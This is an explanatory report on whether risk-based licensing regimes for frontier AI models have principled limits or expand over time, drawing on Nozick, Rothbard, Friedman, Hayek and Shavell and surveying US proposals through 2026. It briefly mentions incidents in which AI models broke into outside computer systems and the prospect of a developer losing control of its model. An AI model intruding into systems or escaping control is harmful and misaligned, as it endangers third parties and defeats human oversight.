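# Do risk-based licensing regimes have principled limits, or do they expand over time?

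## What a risk-based license is, and what a limit on it would be

A license is permission that the state must grant before an activity may lawfully begin. Acting without one is punishable even if no one is harmed. Governments license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. In risk-based licensing, the law sorts activities or products into risk classes, treats everything within a class alike, and requires a license only for the higher-risk classes. The threshold is the measured value at which a license becomes necessary, such as a quantity of a toxin or an amount of computation. Coverage means the people, firms or products that the rule applies to at a given time.

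Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI executives have proposed such a license for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Critics, notably libertarians, object that this kind of power would expand beyond its original scope. Supporters answer that the reason for the license also limits its scope. Deciding between them requires a definition of the license narrow enough to exclude milder forms of regulation, and an agreed way to tell whether a regime has expanded.

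### The license and its milder relatives

Suppose a laboratory has finished training a model and wants to release it on Monday. Under a registration rule, it sends an official its name, the model's name and perhaps the size of the training run. If the form is complete, the official has no ground for refusal, and the laboratory can release the model on Monday. A disclosure duty requires more of the laboratory, which must publish its safety plan and test results. Even if the results are alarming, it may still release the model on Monday as long as it reported them truthfully.

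In an audit, an outsider tests the model, checks whether the laboratory followed its own plan, and reports to a regulator or the public. A bad report can lead to fines and lawsuits, but it does not by itself keep the model off the market. In certification, the laboratory receives a document stating that it meets a standard. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, group voluntary certification with self-regulation and think the two are insufficient for frontier models, though useful for building the standards and expert bodies that stricter rules later rely on. If a statute forbids releasing a model without a certificate, the certificate is in effect a license.

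Liability is the duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm after it has happened. It does not require a laboratory to do anything before releasing a model. If the model later helps someone wreck a power grid, the victims can sue, but liability can affect the decision to release only through the laboratory's fear of that lawsuit.

Under a license, a laboratory has to apply for approval and wait for it before releasing a model. If the official does nothing, the laboratory can't release the model, whereas under registration, disclosure, audit or liability it could. A statute that treats silence as consent after thirty days has therefore turned its license into a notice period. A license also requires the applicant to show that the model is safe enough, while under the other regimes the state or a victim has to show that something is wrong.

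By the same test, some powers that look like licensing are not. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill in autumn 2026 that combines testing, published safety plans and outside evaluators with a power to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could use that power only by asking a federal judge, and only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This is a narrow injunction rather than a license, because a laboratory could release a model unless the government had already won in court.

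A regime can also require a license before a model is released. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) notes that a regime could require permission at the hardware, training or deployment stage. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The conditions might include secure facilities, programs to prevent insider theft, periodic tests during training, and monitoring after release.

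Anderljung and colleagues give reasons for requiring a license for training as well as release: thieves can steal a model before its release, and a developer may use a model internally for months or never release it at all. As precedents, they note that in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, pass security assessments and admit inspectors. The argument matters for the question of limits because anyone who accepts that a dangerous model should not reach the public without permission has some reason to extend the requirement to making one.

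### The proposal to license frontier AI

The proposal entered American politics on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The law firm Pillsbury counted senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, as supporters of a new federal agency. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a licensing regime for advanced models.

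In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing only the highest-risk AI activities, and only where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other forms of regulation look inadequate. They doubted that the models of 2023 met that standard, so this early academic version of the license might have covered nobody when it took effect. They also warned that licensing those models might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

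Altman had spoken of capabilities, but governments turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that they did so because developers can estimate compute in advance, whereas they often learn what a system can do only after they have trained or even released it. Compute is therefore a proxy, something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of the danger it targets. Belfield also sketches a path in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and in time perhaps need approval before training and again before release.

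By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, calling prior government approval of models "disastrous" before another Senate committee (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). Two years earlier, a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation (GigaLaw, *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*). In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's for a different reason. They want the government to build expertise first, partly because regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect and an early mistake would be hard to undo.

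The idea came back in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, asked Congress to license frontier developers before they sell shares to the public, arguing that no fund can compensate for a catastrophe. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are backing a Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require developers to get a federal permit to work on "advanced" AI.

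### The law in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States requires a license to train or release an AI model. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants to make independent testing compulsory, states in *AI Threat Prevention Act* that no federal law requires even a risk evaluation before release. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Bills before Congress would require disclosure and audits or create powers to block or shut down models, but the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found no consensus in early December on which ideas might pass.

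Most of what has passed so far is disclosure law. According to Winter and Bullock, California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies for catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains similar transparency and reporting requirements. Disclosure and audit laws are not licenses, because a laboratory that publishes the required information and submits to audits does not need permission to release a model.

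Export control is the exception, because the United States licenses the sale of advanced AI chips abroad. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers. In June 2026 the department extended export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which the company briefly had to disable.

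Some government review of AI models fits no legal category well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners, then released them to the public in July 2026 after what the company called a green light from the government. Officials then reviewed its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Altman described that review as voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework it uses. By the definition above, this is not a license, because OpenAI was legally free to decline, according to Altman's account. But a company that will not release a model without officials' approval behaves much like a licensed one, and outsiders cannot check the limits of the practice while the framework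 is secret.

### Principled limits and drafted limits

A principled limit is a stopping point that follows from the reason for having the license. One possible limit comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who would count a model's capabilities as dangerous only if access to the model makes the risk of harm significantly higher than it already is without that access. Suppose the laboratory's model can explain how to culture a pathogen, but a textbook and a rival's free model can too. The laboratory's model then adds little risk, so this ability is a weak reason to hold it back.

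This limit can move inward as well as outward. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model may become less risky as society's defenses improve, and their illustrative rules would let regulators clear a model of uncertain risk if about twelve months of monitoring produced no clear evidence of severe danger. A regime that followed the test would therefore remove models from licensing as well as add them, and an observer could check whether it did. One weakness of the test is that two honest officials could disagree about what "significantly" means. Another is that if a thief publishes a dangerous model, later models that are no more capable seem to fall outside the license, which many supporters of licensing would find hard to accept.

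A drafted limit exists only because it is written into the legal text, so whoever can change the text can change the limit. One example is the figure of 50 people in Anthropic's draft. A concern with catastrophe explains why the bill has a floor, but not why the floor is 50 rather than 30 or 500. The figure is still useful because a judge can apply it with less argument than the word "significantly" would cause.

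This report's title combines two questions. The normative question is whether the reason for a license determines where it must stop, and the predictive question is whether regimes of this kind expand in practice. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A legislature might adopt the test of added risk, which gives a reason to stop, and then drop it after an accident, or officials might leave old models on the list because no one has the job of removing them. A dollar figure with no principle behind it can also stand for decades because lawmakers cannot agree on another. A supporter therefore needs more than a sound principle to answer a critic who predicts growth, and the critic cannot show that the principle was missing just by pointing to a history of growth.

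The principle can even require a licensing regime to grow. If more laboratories start building models that could help make a biological weapon, a license aimed at that danger should cover more laboratories. To support the charge, the critic needs evidence that the newly covered activities are less dangerous than the original ones, or that the original reason for licensing does not apply to them.

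### Four ways a regime can widen

"Expansion" covers several different changes, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

1. *The threshold moves.* A legislature or agency lowers the figure, or adds a second proxy that catches people whom the first one missed. Successive versions of the text show the change directly.

2. *More people cross a fixed threshold.* The text stays as it was while the industry grows past it. The measure is a yearly count of covered firms or models, set beside the size of the whole industry. Belfield thought a training run of 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP possible by 2030. A threshold frozen at the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that he took as the emerging standard would by then reach runs one two-thousandth the size of the largest. He reports that the figure is meant to rise over time for this reason.

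3. *Duties on those covered grow.* The same firms must do more. One can list the conditions in force each year, estimate the cost of meeting them, and record how long an applicant waits for a decision. Belfield's path from notice to assessment to approval is growth of this kind, laid out in advance.

4. *Officials gain discretion.* The measure is how many terms an official may define or alter without a new statute, and whether a court can review the result. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, as Wilkins describes it, a cabinet secretary would define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology changes. Anthropic's draft leaves the decision to halt a model with a judge. The case for discretion is speed: Smith argues that a licensing body must be able to react quickly and flexibly to unexpected breakthroughs, which a detailed statute may not allow.

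The number of firms a regime covers and the duties it places on them can move in opposite directions. An agency might raise its compute threshold and exempt half the firms it covers, while requiring the rest to seek approval before training as well as before release. A count of firms would show the regime shrinking, even though it had expanded for the firms still covered. Belfield's program roughly follows this pattern, with a threshold that rises so that few companies exceed it and duties on those companies that increase toward required approval. He also expects the structures already in place to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonize standards. He considers this an advantage of the program, though a critic of licensing could cite the same forecast as an objection.

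## When a risk may be forbidden before it causes harm

A licensing requirement stops people who have not hurt anyone and may never do so. Libertarians, and anyone else who believes individuals have rights against force, must therefore explain how a mere chance of harm can justify using it. Two simple answers fail. One is that any chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation, which would make violations of driving to work and lighting a stove in an apartment block. The other is that only actual harm counts, which would mean that nobody may interfere with a man who holds a revolver with one bullet to a stranger's head and pulls the trigger, unless the gun fires.

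Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, discusses the objection that a right against risk would rule out all ordinary activities. He examines two replies. A rights theorist can set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, or can say that rights are not absolute and that every infringement, however small, creates a duty to compensate. Licensing depends on the threshold, while the duty to compensate leads toward liability.

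The revolver case shows why philosophers do not give up on a right against risk. Martin Smith considers a case in which A endangers B but B comes to no harm. B or a bystander could still have used extreme force to stop A, and a court could rightly punish A afterwards. The obvious candidate for the right A infringed is B's right not to bear the risk, but accepting that right brings back the problem of paralysis.

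Judith Jarvis Thomson, in her essay "Imposing Risks", imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbor's death. She claims that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. These claims seem to conflict, since she caused the death by turning on the stove. They are also of little use to an official with a license application, who must decide before the outcome is known. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the philosopher John Oberdiek rejects Thomson's reliance on the actual facts. He judges a risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have gathered before acting. A licensing regime needs something like Oberdiek's view, but its coverage can then grow or shrink as the evidence changes, even if the danger stays the same.

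### Nozick's search for a line

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) tries to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with consent. In Chapter 4, he asks why people may not also cross it without consent if they pay full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off.

Part of his answer is about fairness. Suppose a collector would pay up to $500 for a painting that its owner would sell for as little as $300. If the collector may take it and pay $300, he keeps the whole $200 gain that the two would otherwise have bargained over.

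The other part is the argument from general fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim lucky. But if the same man is told that someone may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 for it, he will spend the month afraid. He would not be afraid in this way if he were told that someone might take his car and compensate him fully. An attacker can compensate his victim, but nobody compensates the people who feared an attack that never came. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting acts that people fear even when they expect full payment.

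Fear is a poor limit on licensing because a much-publicized chatbot may frighten millions of people, while a laboratory that quietly keeps a dangerous virus frightens nobody. Nozick grants that people raised among random attacks might learn to tolerate them, in which case fear would not be a deep explanation of why we prohibit anything. In the next chapter, he considers a man who consults tea leaves to decide whom to punish. Nozick thinks others may stop this man even if he does it only once in ten years and creates no general fear.

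To decide how small a chance of harm one person may impose on another, Nozick first considers a single cut-off probability for all harms, then a cut-off that falls as the harm gets worse. This suggests a fixed value of expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size). An act would violate a person's rights if its expected harm to that person reached the value. The natural choice is the smallest harm that violates rights when it is certain, but in the natural-rights tradition stealing a penny violates rights, so the value can be no higher than a penny.

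If an expected loss of one cent, equal to the theft of a penny, is enough to violate someone's rights, many ordinary activities would do so. With a life valued at $10 million, even a 1-in-100-million chance of killing someone has an expected harm of ten cents. A theorist who raises the threshold to a dollar has to explain why a certain loss of one cent violates rights when an expected loss of ninety-nine cents does not. Nozick finds it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for the natural-rights tradition to draw this line.

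He allows that asking for a point on a continuous scale may make every answer except zero and one look arbitrary, and that a better theory might draw the line from other considerations. But he knew of no satisfactory theory of that kind. Decades later, Steigleder still thinks, in *Risk and Rights*, that philosophers have produced only sketches.

Without a cut-off, Nozick is left with three policies for a risky act: prohibit it, allow it if the actor compensates those he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. Paying everyone exposed seems fairest, but calculating and making the payments would be enormously expensive. Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let others impose normal risks on them in exchange for the freedom to do the same. Nozick objects that children who die from such risks never get the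 benefit. This exchange fits frontier AI even less well than it fits children, because most of the people a laboratory might endanger will never train a model of their own.

Nozick's own proposal is prohibition with compensation. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a ban on his driving would seriously disadvantage him in a society built around cars. Nozick thinks that others may forbid him to drive, but only if they compensate him for this disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. This requirement should appeal to anyone worried about expansion, because if the public gains less from a prohibition than the prohibited people lose, it will be unable or unwilling to compensate them and so will not impose the prohibition.

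Nozick's compensation requirement would not restrain the public from refusing frontier licenses, because it covers only disadvantages relative to the normal situation. He says that a manufacturer barred from a dangerous process has no claim if other profitable processes are open to him. A company that could not get a license for its largest model, but could sell smaller ones, would be in the same position, so the public could refuse the license without paying compensation. Much also depends on how one describes the activity, since Nozick admits that using the dangerous process is also a way of "earning a living", which nearly everyone does.

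*Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz, 1978) calls Nozick's solution for risky but non-aggressive acts "radically mistaken". *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that Nozick's larger justification of the state fails at every step. Nozick himself was uneasy about using a principle whose details he had not worked out.

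In his sixth chapter, Nozick draws a line that is more useful for licensing. It depends on whether someone must make another wrong decision before the harm can happen, not on how probable the harm is. Suppose a country has started a roulette wheel that will inflict the damage of war on its neighbor with probability 0.025. The neighbor may attack to stop it, because nobody has to do anything more for the harm to happen. Now suppose the country is only building up its army, and experts put the chance of an eventual invasion at the same 0.025. Nozick thinks the neighbor may not attack in this case, because the army will do harm only if its government later makes another wrong decision.

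The distinction separates two dangers of AI that licensing proposals usually treat together. A developer that may lose control of its model resembles the country with the wheel. A developer whose model might help a terrorist is closer to someone who publishes the plans of bank alarm systems, Nozick's example of an act that is harmless unless another person decides to do wrong. His principle as first stated would protect the publisher, though he leaves open the case of an act that could have no purpose except to help wrongdoers. A license that followed this principle would cover accidents and loss of control but probably not misuse, so it would leave out much of the concern about biological weapons. Nozick had no reason to consider whether an AI agent's own choice counts as a further decision.

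### Rothbard's overt act, and two objections to it

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard (1982) sets a much stricter limit on what the law may forbid. He would make an act illegal only if it physically invades another person or that person's justly held property. A victim may use force only after the aggressor has begun an overt act that threatens an imminent invasion. Frowning at someone or owning a weapon does not qualify, but pointing a gun at someone does, so the victim may use force before the gun is fired.

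Rothbard sets no threshold of risk because he thinks risk is subjective, so nobody can compare one person's risk with another's or add them up. In his view, the law can only shift risk from one person to another. If Smith may shoot as soon as he feels endangered, Smith is safer and everyone who might alarm him is less safe. When it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression, Rothbard wants the courts to do nothing, and he thinks evidence that merely tips the balance, at 51 percent, is far too weak to justify force. A license puts the burden of proof on the applicant instead, so no threshold, however high, would make it acceptable to him. This is the clearest principled limit in the literature, but it rules out risk-based licensing entirely.

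One objection is that the law may act too late. A laboratory that grows an engineered virus behind a faulty seal has not aimed a threat at anyone. Once the virus leaves the property, the invasion has happened and cannot be reversed. Rothbard believes in strict liability, under which people pay for the harm they cause even if they meant none and took care, so the laboratory would owe damages. Whether the prospect of damages could have led the laboratory to maintain the seal is a question for the economics of liability.

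People have long associated Lockean rights, the kind that both Nozick and Rothbard defend, with a government that leaves business alone. *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (Railton, 1985) argues that these rights have different implications when applied to pollution, and doubts that they can yield an adequate account of imposing risk. Rothbard's own position illustrates the difficulty. He holds that an invasion need not do any damage, and cites with approval an English judge's remark of 1704 that the least touching of another in anger is a battery. A speck of soot on a neighbor's lawn touches his property too. Counting it as an invasion would make everyone with a chimney an aggressor, and avoiding that result requires someone to decide how much soot is too much. *Bet On It Book Club*, a series of blog posts on Rothbard, similarly objects that a private individual and a factory owner could both plead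 that their emissions are "reasonable", and that libertarian principle gives no clear way to choose between them.

Some writers in Rothbard's own tradition would forbid an object outright. In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Block and Block (2000) add geography to the debate over weapons. They argue that a weapon is defensive only if its owner can use it against an aggressor alone, which depends on who else is nearby. A homeowner can aim a rifle at a burglar, but nobody can confine a nuclear explosion to the guilty on a populated planet, so the Blocks treat merely possessing such a bomb anywhere on Earth as aggression.

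This limit would be narrow, because it depends on what the weapon can do, not on how likely its owner is to use it. It would not cover frontier models in general, because most uses of a model hurt no bystanders. But it is hard to reconcile with Rothbard's remark that simple possession is no assault. *Property Rights and Gun Control* (Fegley and Dominiak, 2021) also objects that the Blocks ignore property rights in land and other scarce goods, and that they let third parties' subjective claims to feel threatened decide whether aggression has occurred. If the second objection is right, the limit disappears, because coverage would widen whenever more people felt afraid. Block's *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control* replies that his critics have no theory of gun rights of their own. That may be true, but it does not explain why a feeling of threat should decide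 whether aggression has occurred.

### Testing the stopping points

Probability is the simplest test for when a risk may be forbidden, but it is a poor one alone. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists several technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation. A rule that uses only probability treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a window the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying a city. It also ignores benefits. Society allows trains because it values them, though Nozick notes that a railroad may endanger a passerby as much as a forced game of Russian roulette would if the gun had enough chambers.

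The probability assigned to a risk depends on the period measured and on how the activity is divided among companies. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 3 percent over thirty years. If a license is required only above 1 in 1,000, a company with a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster could split into ten companies with a 1-in-1,000 chance each, and none would need a license.

Expected harm takes severity into account but faces the penny problem. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) examines methods for appraising probabilistic combinations of outcomes and concludes that they do not solve the moral problem. Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something weightier overrides it. Whoever creates a risk must then justify it to those exposed, much as an applicant must justify a license. How far licensing could spread on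 this view depends on what can override the right. Driving would escape licensing if an exchange of risks like Fried's were enough, but almost no activity would escape if hardly anything were enough.

Imminence gives officials and courts something they can observe. But for some dangers, like that of the laboratory with the faulty seal, the last chance to prevent the harm comes long before the harm is near. One could draw the line at that last chance instead. Nozick mentions a principle of roughly this form, under which others may step in only when someone passes the last clear point at which he could reverse his final wrong decision. There is a reason for drawing the line there, but it moves earlier as a technology becomes harder to recall. If thieves can copy a model as soon as it exists, the last safe moment may fall before training. Anderljung and colleagues gave a similar argument for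 licensing training as well as release, so a critic of licensing could accept the principle and still dislike its consequences.

Irreversibility explains why payment afterwards may not be enough. Nozick accepts that some injuries may be beyond compensation, and death is the hardest case. As a partial remedy, he suggests that a person could sell the right to whatever his estate would receive if someone else's risky act killed him. A company that buys many such claims would pay him in advance, so he would get some benefit while alive. The scheme works for scattered accidents but fails for a catastrophe that bankrupts whoever caused it or destroys the companies that bought the claims, which is a reason to treat such catastrophes separately. Irreversibility alone is too broad a test for forbidding a risk, since every road death is irreversible. Adding scale narrows the class of harms but leaves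 open how probable a catastrophe must be before the state may act.

Whether the people at risk have consented provides a firmer limit. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, does not count dangers to employees and customers on someone's premises, or even the risks of using a road, as "imposed", because those questions depend on agreements between the parties. If officials justify a frontier license by the danger to people who never agreed to bear it, they cannot use the same justification to protect adult users from a chatbot's bad advice. An observer could check whether a regime had crossed this line. However, consent does not help decide which risks to outsiders may be forbidden, because no developer can ask millions of strangers for it.

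A theorist might add a requirement of fault. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a right against negligent, reckless or intentional risk imposition, and a liberty to act in other ways. A careful developer would not violate this right, but someone has to decide how much care is enough, and "negligent" is no more exact than "reasonable".

A legislature can use these considerations to decide what kind of harm justifies requiring a license, but they don't determine the number in the statute. In that respect, the number is a drafted limit.

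### Ten thousand small risks

Suppose a statute requires a license for any developer whose yearly chance of causing a disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000. A developer with a 1 in 100 chance would need a license, but ten thousand others with a 1 in 10,000 chance each would not.

The expected number of disasters from the small developers is 10,000 × 1/10,000, or one a year. If their failures are independent, the chance of a year without a disaster is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. Because the rights belong to individuals, suppose also that each disaster kills one person in a hundred at random.

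| | The one licensed developer | The ten thousand exempt developers together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disasters in a year | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one disaster | 1% | about 63% |
| A given person's chance of dying | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |

The 63 percent figure assumes that the small developers fail independently. If they all used copies of one flawed model and failed together or not at all, the chance of any disaster in a given year would be 1 in 10,000. The expected number of disasters per year would still be one, because a bad year would bring ten thousand of them.

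If the reason for licensing the large developer is to prevent disasters, it applies even more strongly to the small developers, who together would be expected to cause a hundred times as many. But holding their combined chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000 would mean letting about ten of them operate and stopping the other 9,990. Safer technology would not necessarily end the need for limits. A million developers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, would again produce one expected disaster, and officials would have the same reason to intervene. Because that reason depends on the total risk, it provides no principled basis for a threshold set for each developer.

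The reason might instead be that nobody may impose more than a certain level of danger on others. In that case, small developers remain exempt however many there are, and the public remains exposed to the 63 percent risk.

Rothbard could accept that result, since he denies that anyone can add risks together, and in his view an outcome that no single person caused is not an act of aggression. His answer is consistent, but it would also exempt the large developer, so it cannot justify licensing the large developer while exempting the small ones.

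When many small risks add up to a serious danger, Nozick thinks people may band together to prohibit the combined activity. Banning every part of it would be needlessly strict, because some could continue safely. Yet he says that no person or group in a state of nature is entitled to choose who may continue. An association has only the rights its members give it, and no member had a right to pick ten developers out of ten thousand. The developers could hold a lottery for a limited number of saleable permits, but each would do better to stay out and carry on while the others cut back. A legislature could impose the lottery by force, but someone who agrees with Nozick that no new rights arise at the level of the group would have to explain where the legislature got the right to do so.

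A cap with tradable permits would at least spare officials from judging each developer. Nozick calls a similar proposal for pollution "elegant" but regrets that it needs a central decision about the total allowed. A critic worried about expansion would see that decision as the danger, because whoever sets the cap can tighten it.

The rights theorist can also use Holm's other strategy, which is to require every small developer to pay for the risk it adds. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of it has an expected cost of $10 million a year. Developers whose work was worth less than that would stop, without anyone having to choose which ones. This works only if someone can estimate such small chances and money can compensate for the loss.

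In frontier AI, another reply is that if ten thousand developers build on a model that one company released, the company's decision to release it created the combined risk. A per-developer threshold could therefore apply to that company and leave the others alone. This reply is plausible for accidents caused by a flaw in the shared model. For misuse, it faces Nozick's objection about other people's wrong decisions. It also does not cover developers who train their own models from scratch.

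The strength of the charge of expansion depends largely on the legislature's original reason for licensing. If it licensed the large developer to prevent disasters and years later extends the license requirement to the ten thousand, it is still acting on that reason. If its reason was that the large developer was imposing more danger than any one company may impose, the same extension would need a new justification.

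## Whether liability can replace permission

Rothbard would let the laboratory with the faulty seal grow its virus, and make it pay if the virus escaped. Other critics of licensing also prefer liability, but without relying on natural rights. They argue that officials know too little to decide in advance, that licensing spreads, and that the threat of a lawsuit makes firms careful at a lower cost. The last claim matters most for the limits of licensing, because if lawsuits make some dangerous firms careful but not others, licenses could be required only of the others.

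### Friedman's objection and his exception

The economist Milton Friedman argued against occupational licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He used medicine as his main example because he thought the case for licensing was stronger there than in most fields, and still concluded that states should abolish the medical license. Anyone could then treat patients, but would bear "legal and financial responsibility" for harm done through fraud or negligence. Friedman expected many patients to rely on large medical groups, which would choose good doctors to protect their reputations, much as a department store chooses its goods.

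Friedman's argument depends on who bears the harm. When a doctor harms only his own patient, Friedman sees no ground for the state to intervene, because the two have a voluntary contract. But an incompetent doctor may start an epidemic among people who never hired him. Friedman calls such harms to outsiders "neighborhood effects" and accepts them as a reason for licensing, to be weighed against its drawbacks. The test of consent in the Cato Institute's article makes the same distinction between outsiders and willing customers.

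Friedman then says that he can hardly see any case in which licensing is better than certification. This is plausible for risks to the patient, who can learn what he needs to know from a certificate. But it is not plausible for epidemics, because a patient who knowingly picks an uncertified doctor also exposes his neighbors to infection. Lawsuits would not solve this problem, since no doctor could pay for the harm an epidemic causes, and Friedman's plan for medicine has no separate provision for epidemics.

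He also predicts that licensing will spread. Members of a trade press to turn registration into certification and certification into licensing, while people who fail to get a license take up other work and lose interest in the rules. His evidence comes from the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that state laws licensed more than 80 occupations by 1952. In 1929, none of 18 states in one study required barbers to graduate from a barber college. By the 1950s, states typically required at least 1,000 hours of barber college, followed by an apprenticeship. Some conditions had nothing to do with the job. A Texas law of 1952, for example, made pharmacists swear that they were not Communists.

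Both coverage and duties grew in these cases, but the cases are weak evidence about frontier AI. According to Friedman, supporters of occupational licensing mostly argued that customers need protection from their own ignorance. The spread of licenses justified that way does not show that a license confined to neighborhood effects would spread too. Gellhorn drew a milder conclusion than Friedman from the same facts. He thought licensing had gone much too far but had some real uses, and he wanted better procedures. Friedman expected procedures to fail and put his hope in a general presumption against such state action, which would make each new exception hard to win.

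### Knowledge, discretion and experiment

Critics of licensing get their main argument about knowledge from Friedrich Hayek. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he observed that much of the information an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and that no central authority can gather it. An official who reviews a frontier model has this problem too, because the engineers who built the model know more about its flaws than the official does, and because nobody yet knows what its future users would do with it.

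Hayek also distrusted official discretion. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wanted governments to act under rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how officials will use their power. A license that depends on a published figure, such as an amount of training compute, meets this demand better than one that depends on an official's judgment that a model is safe enough. But the figure contains little of the scattered knowledge that Hayek valued, and an official who studies each model needs more discretion to use more of that knowledge. Lawsuits ease this conflict somewhat, because a court decides after the harm, when it can learn more of the facts.

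The policy analyst Adam Thierer made this outlook a default rule for technology. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they arise. This places the burden of proof on the regulator. Friedman gives a reason to prefer this default, which is that perhaps one in many thousands of cranks and outsiders makes an advance, and a license shuts out all of them. Thierer's rule allows licensing where the evidence of serious harm is compelling, but it is hardest to apply when the first clear evidence of a danger might be a disaster.

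Some objections to licensing AI don't depend on libertarian premises. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments could not enforce a rule allowing only licensed companies to build state-of-the-art models. They also argued that the rule would protect incumbents from competition and make the risks worse. Such a rule could fail to stop criminals and foreign states yet protect incumbents if universities and start-ups obeyed it. Supporters can answer that even a poorly enforced license reduces the number of people with access to dangerous models. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer strengthening society's defenses to restricting who may build models.

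Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, is more worried about concentrated power. In "AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment" (2023), he argues that strict licensing would leave the most capable models to governments and a few companies, who could use them to dominate everyone else. He would rather regulate harmful uses and keep development open. His argument holds even if licensing officials are competent and honest, because the danger comes from so few people having the models. It is weaker against a license that many developers could obtain. Liability avoids the problem in principle because it does not restrict who may build a model, but it helps only if it makes developers careful.

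### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published as a journal article in 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compares lawsuits and safety rules on economic grounds. He uses four considerations: whether firms or officials know more about a risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they will face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He thinks actual practice roughly follows these considerations, with courts handling the typical accident and regulators directly constraining major hazards to health and the environment.

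Liability works well when firms understand their own risks best, because each can then choose precautions that suit its circumstances. Officials who cannot tell firms apart must set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Frontier developers know their models better than officials do, but a government may know more about which hostile groups are looking for help with a weapon. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) allows for officials who know things that firms don't, and finds that regulation can then correct firms that underestimate the danger.

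Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm to its source, or if many people each suffer a little of it. The difficulty of tracing harm is a serious weakness of liability for AI, since an attacker who used a model might leave no sign of which one. Liability is cheaper to administer in one respect, because courts act only after harm, whereas an agency must review every applicant. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. An agency that licensed only a handful of frontier developers would also have few applications to review.

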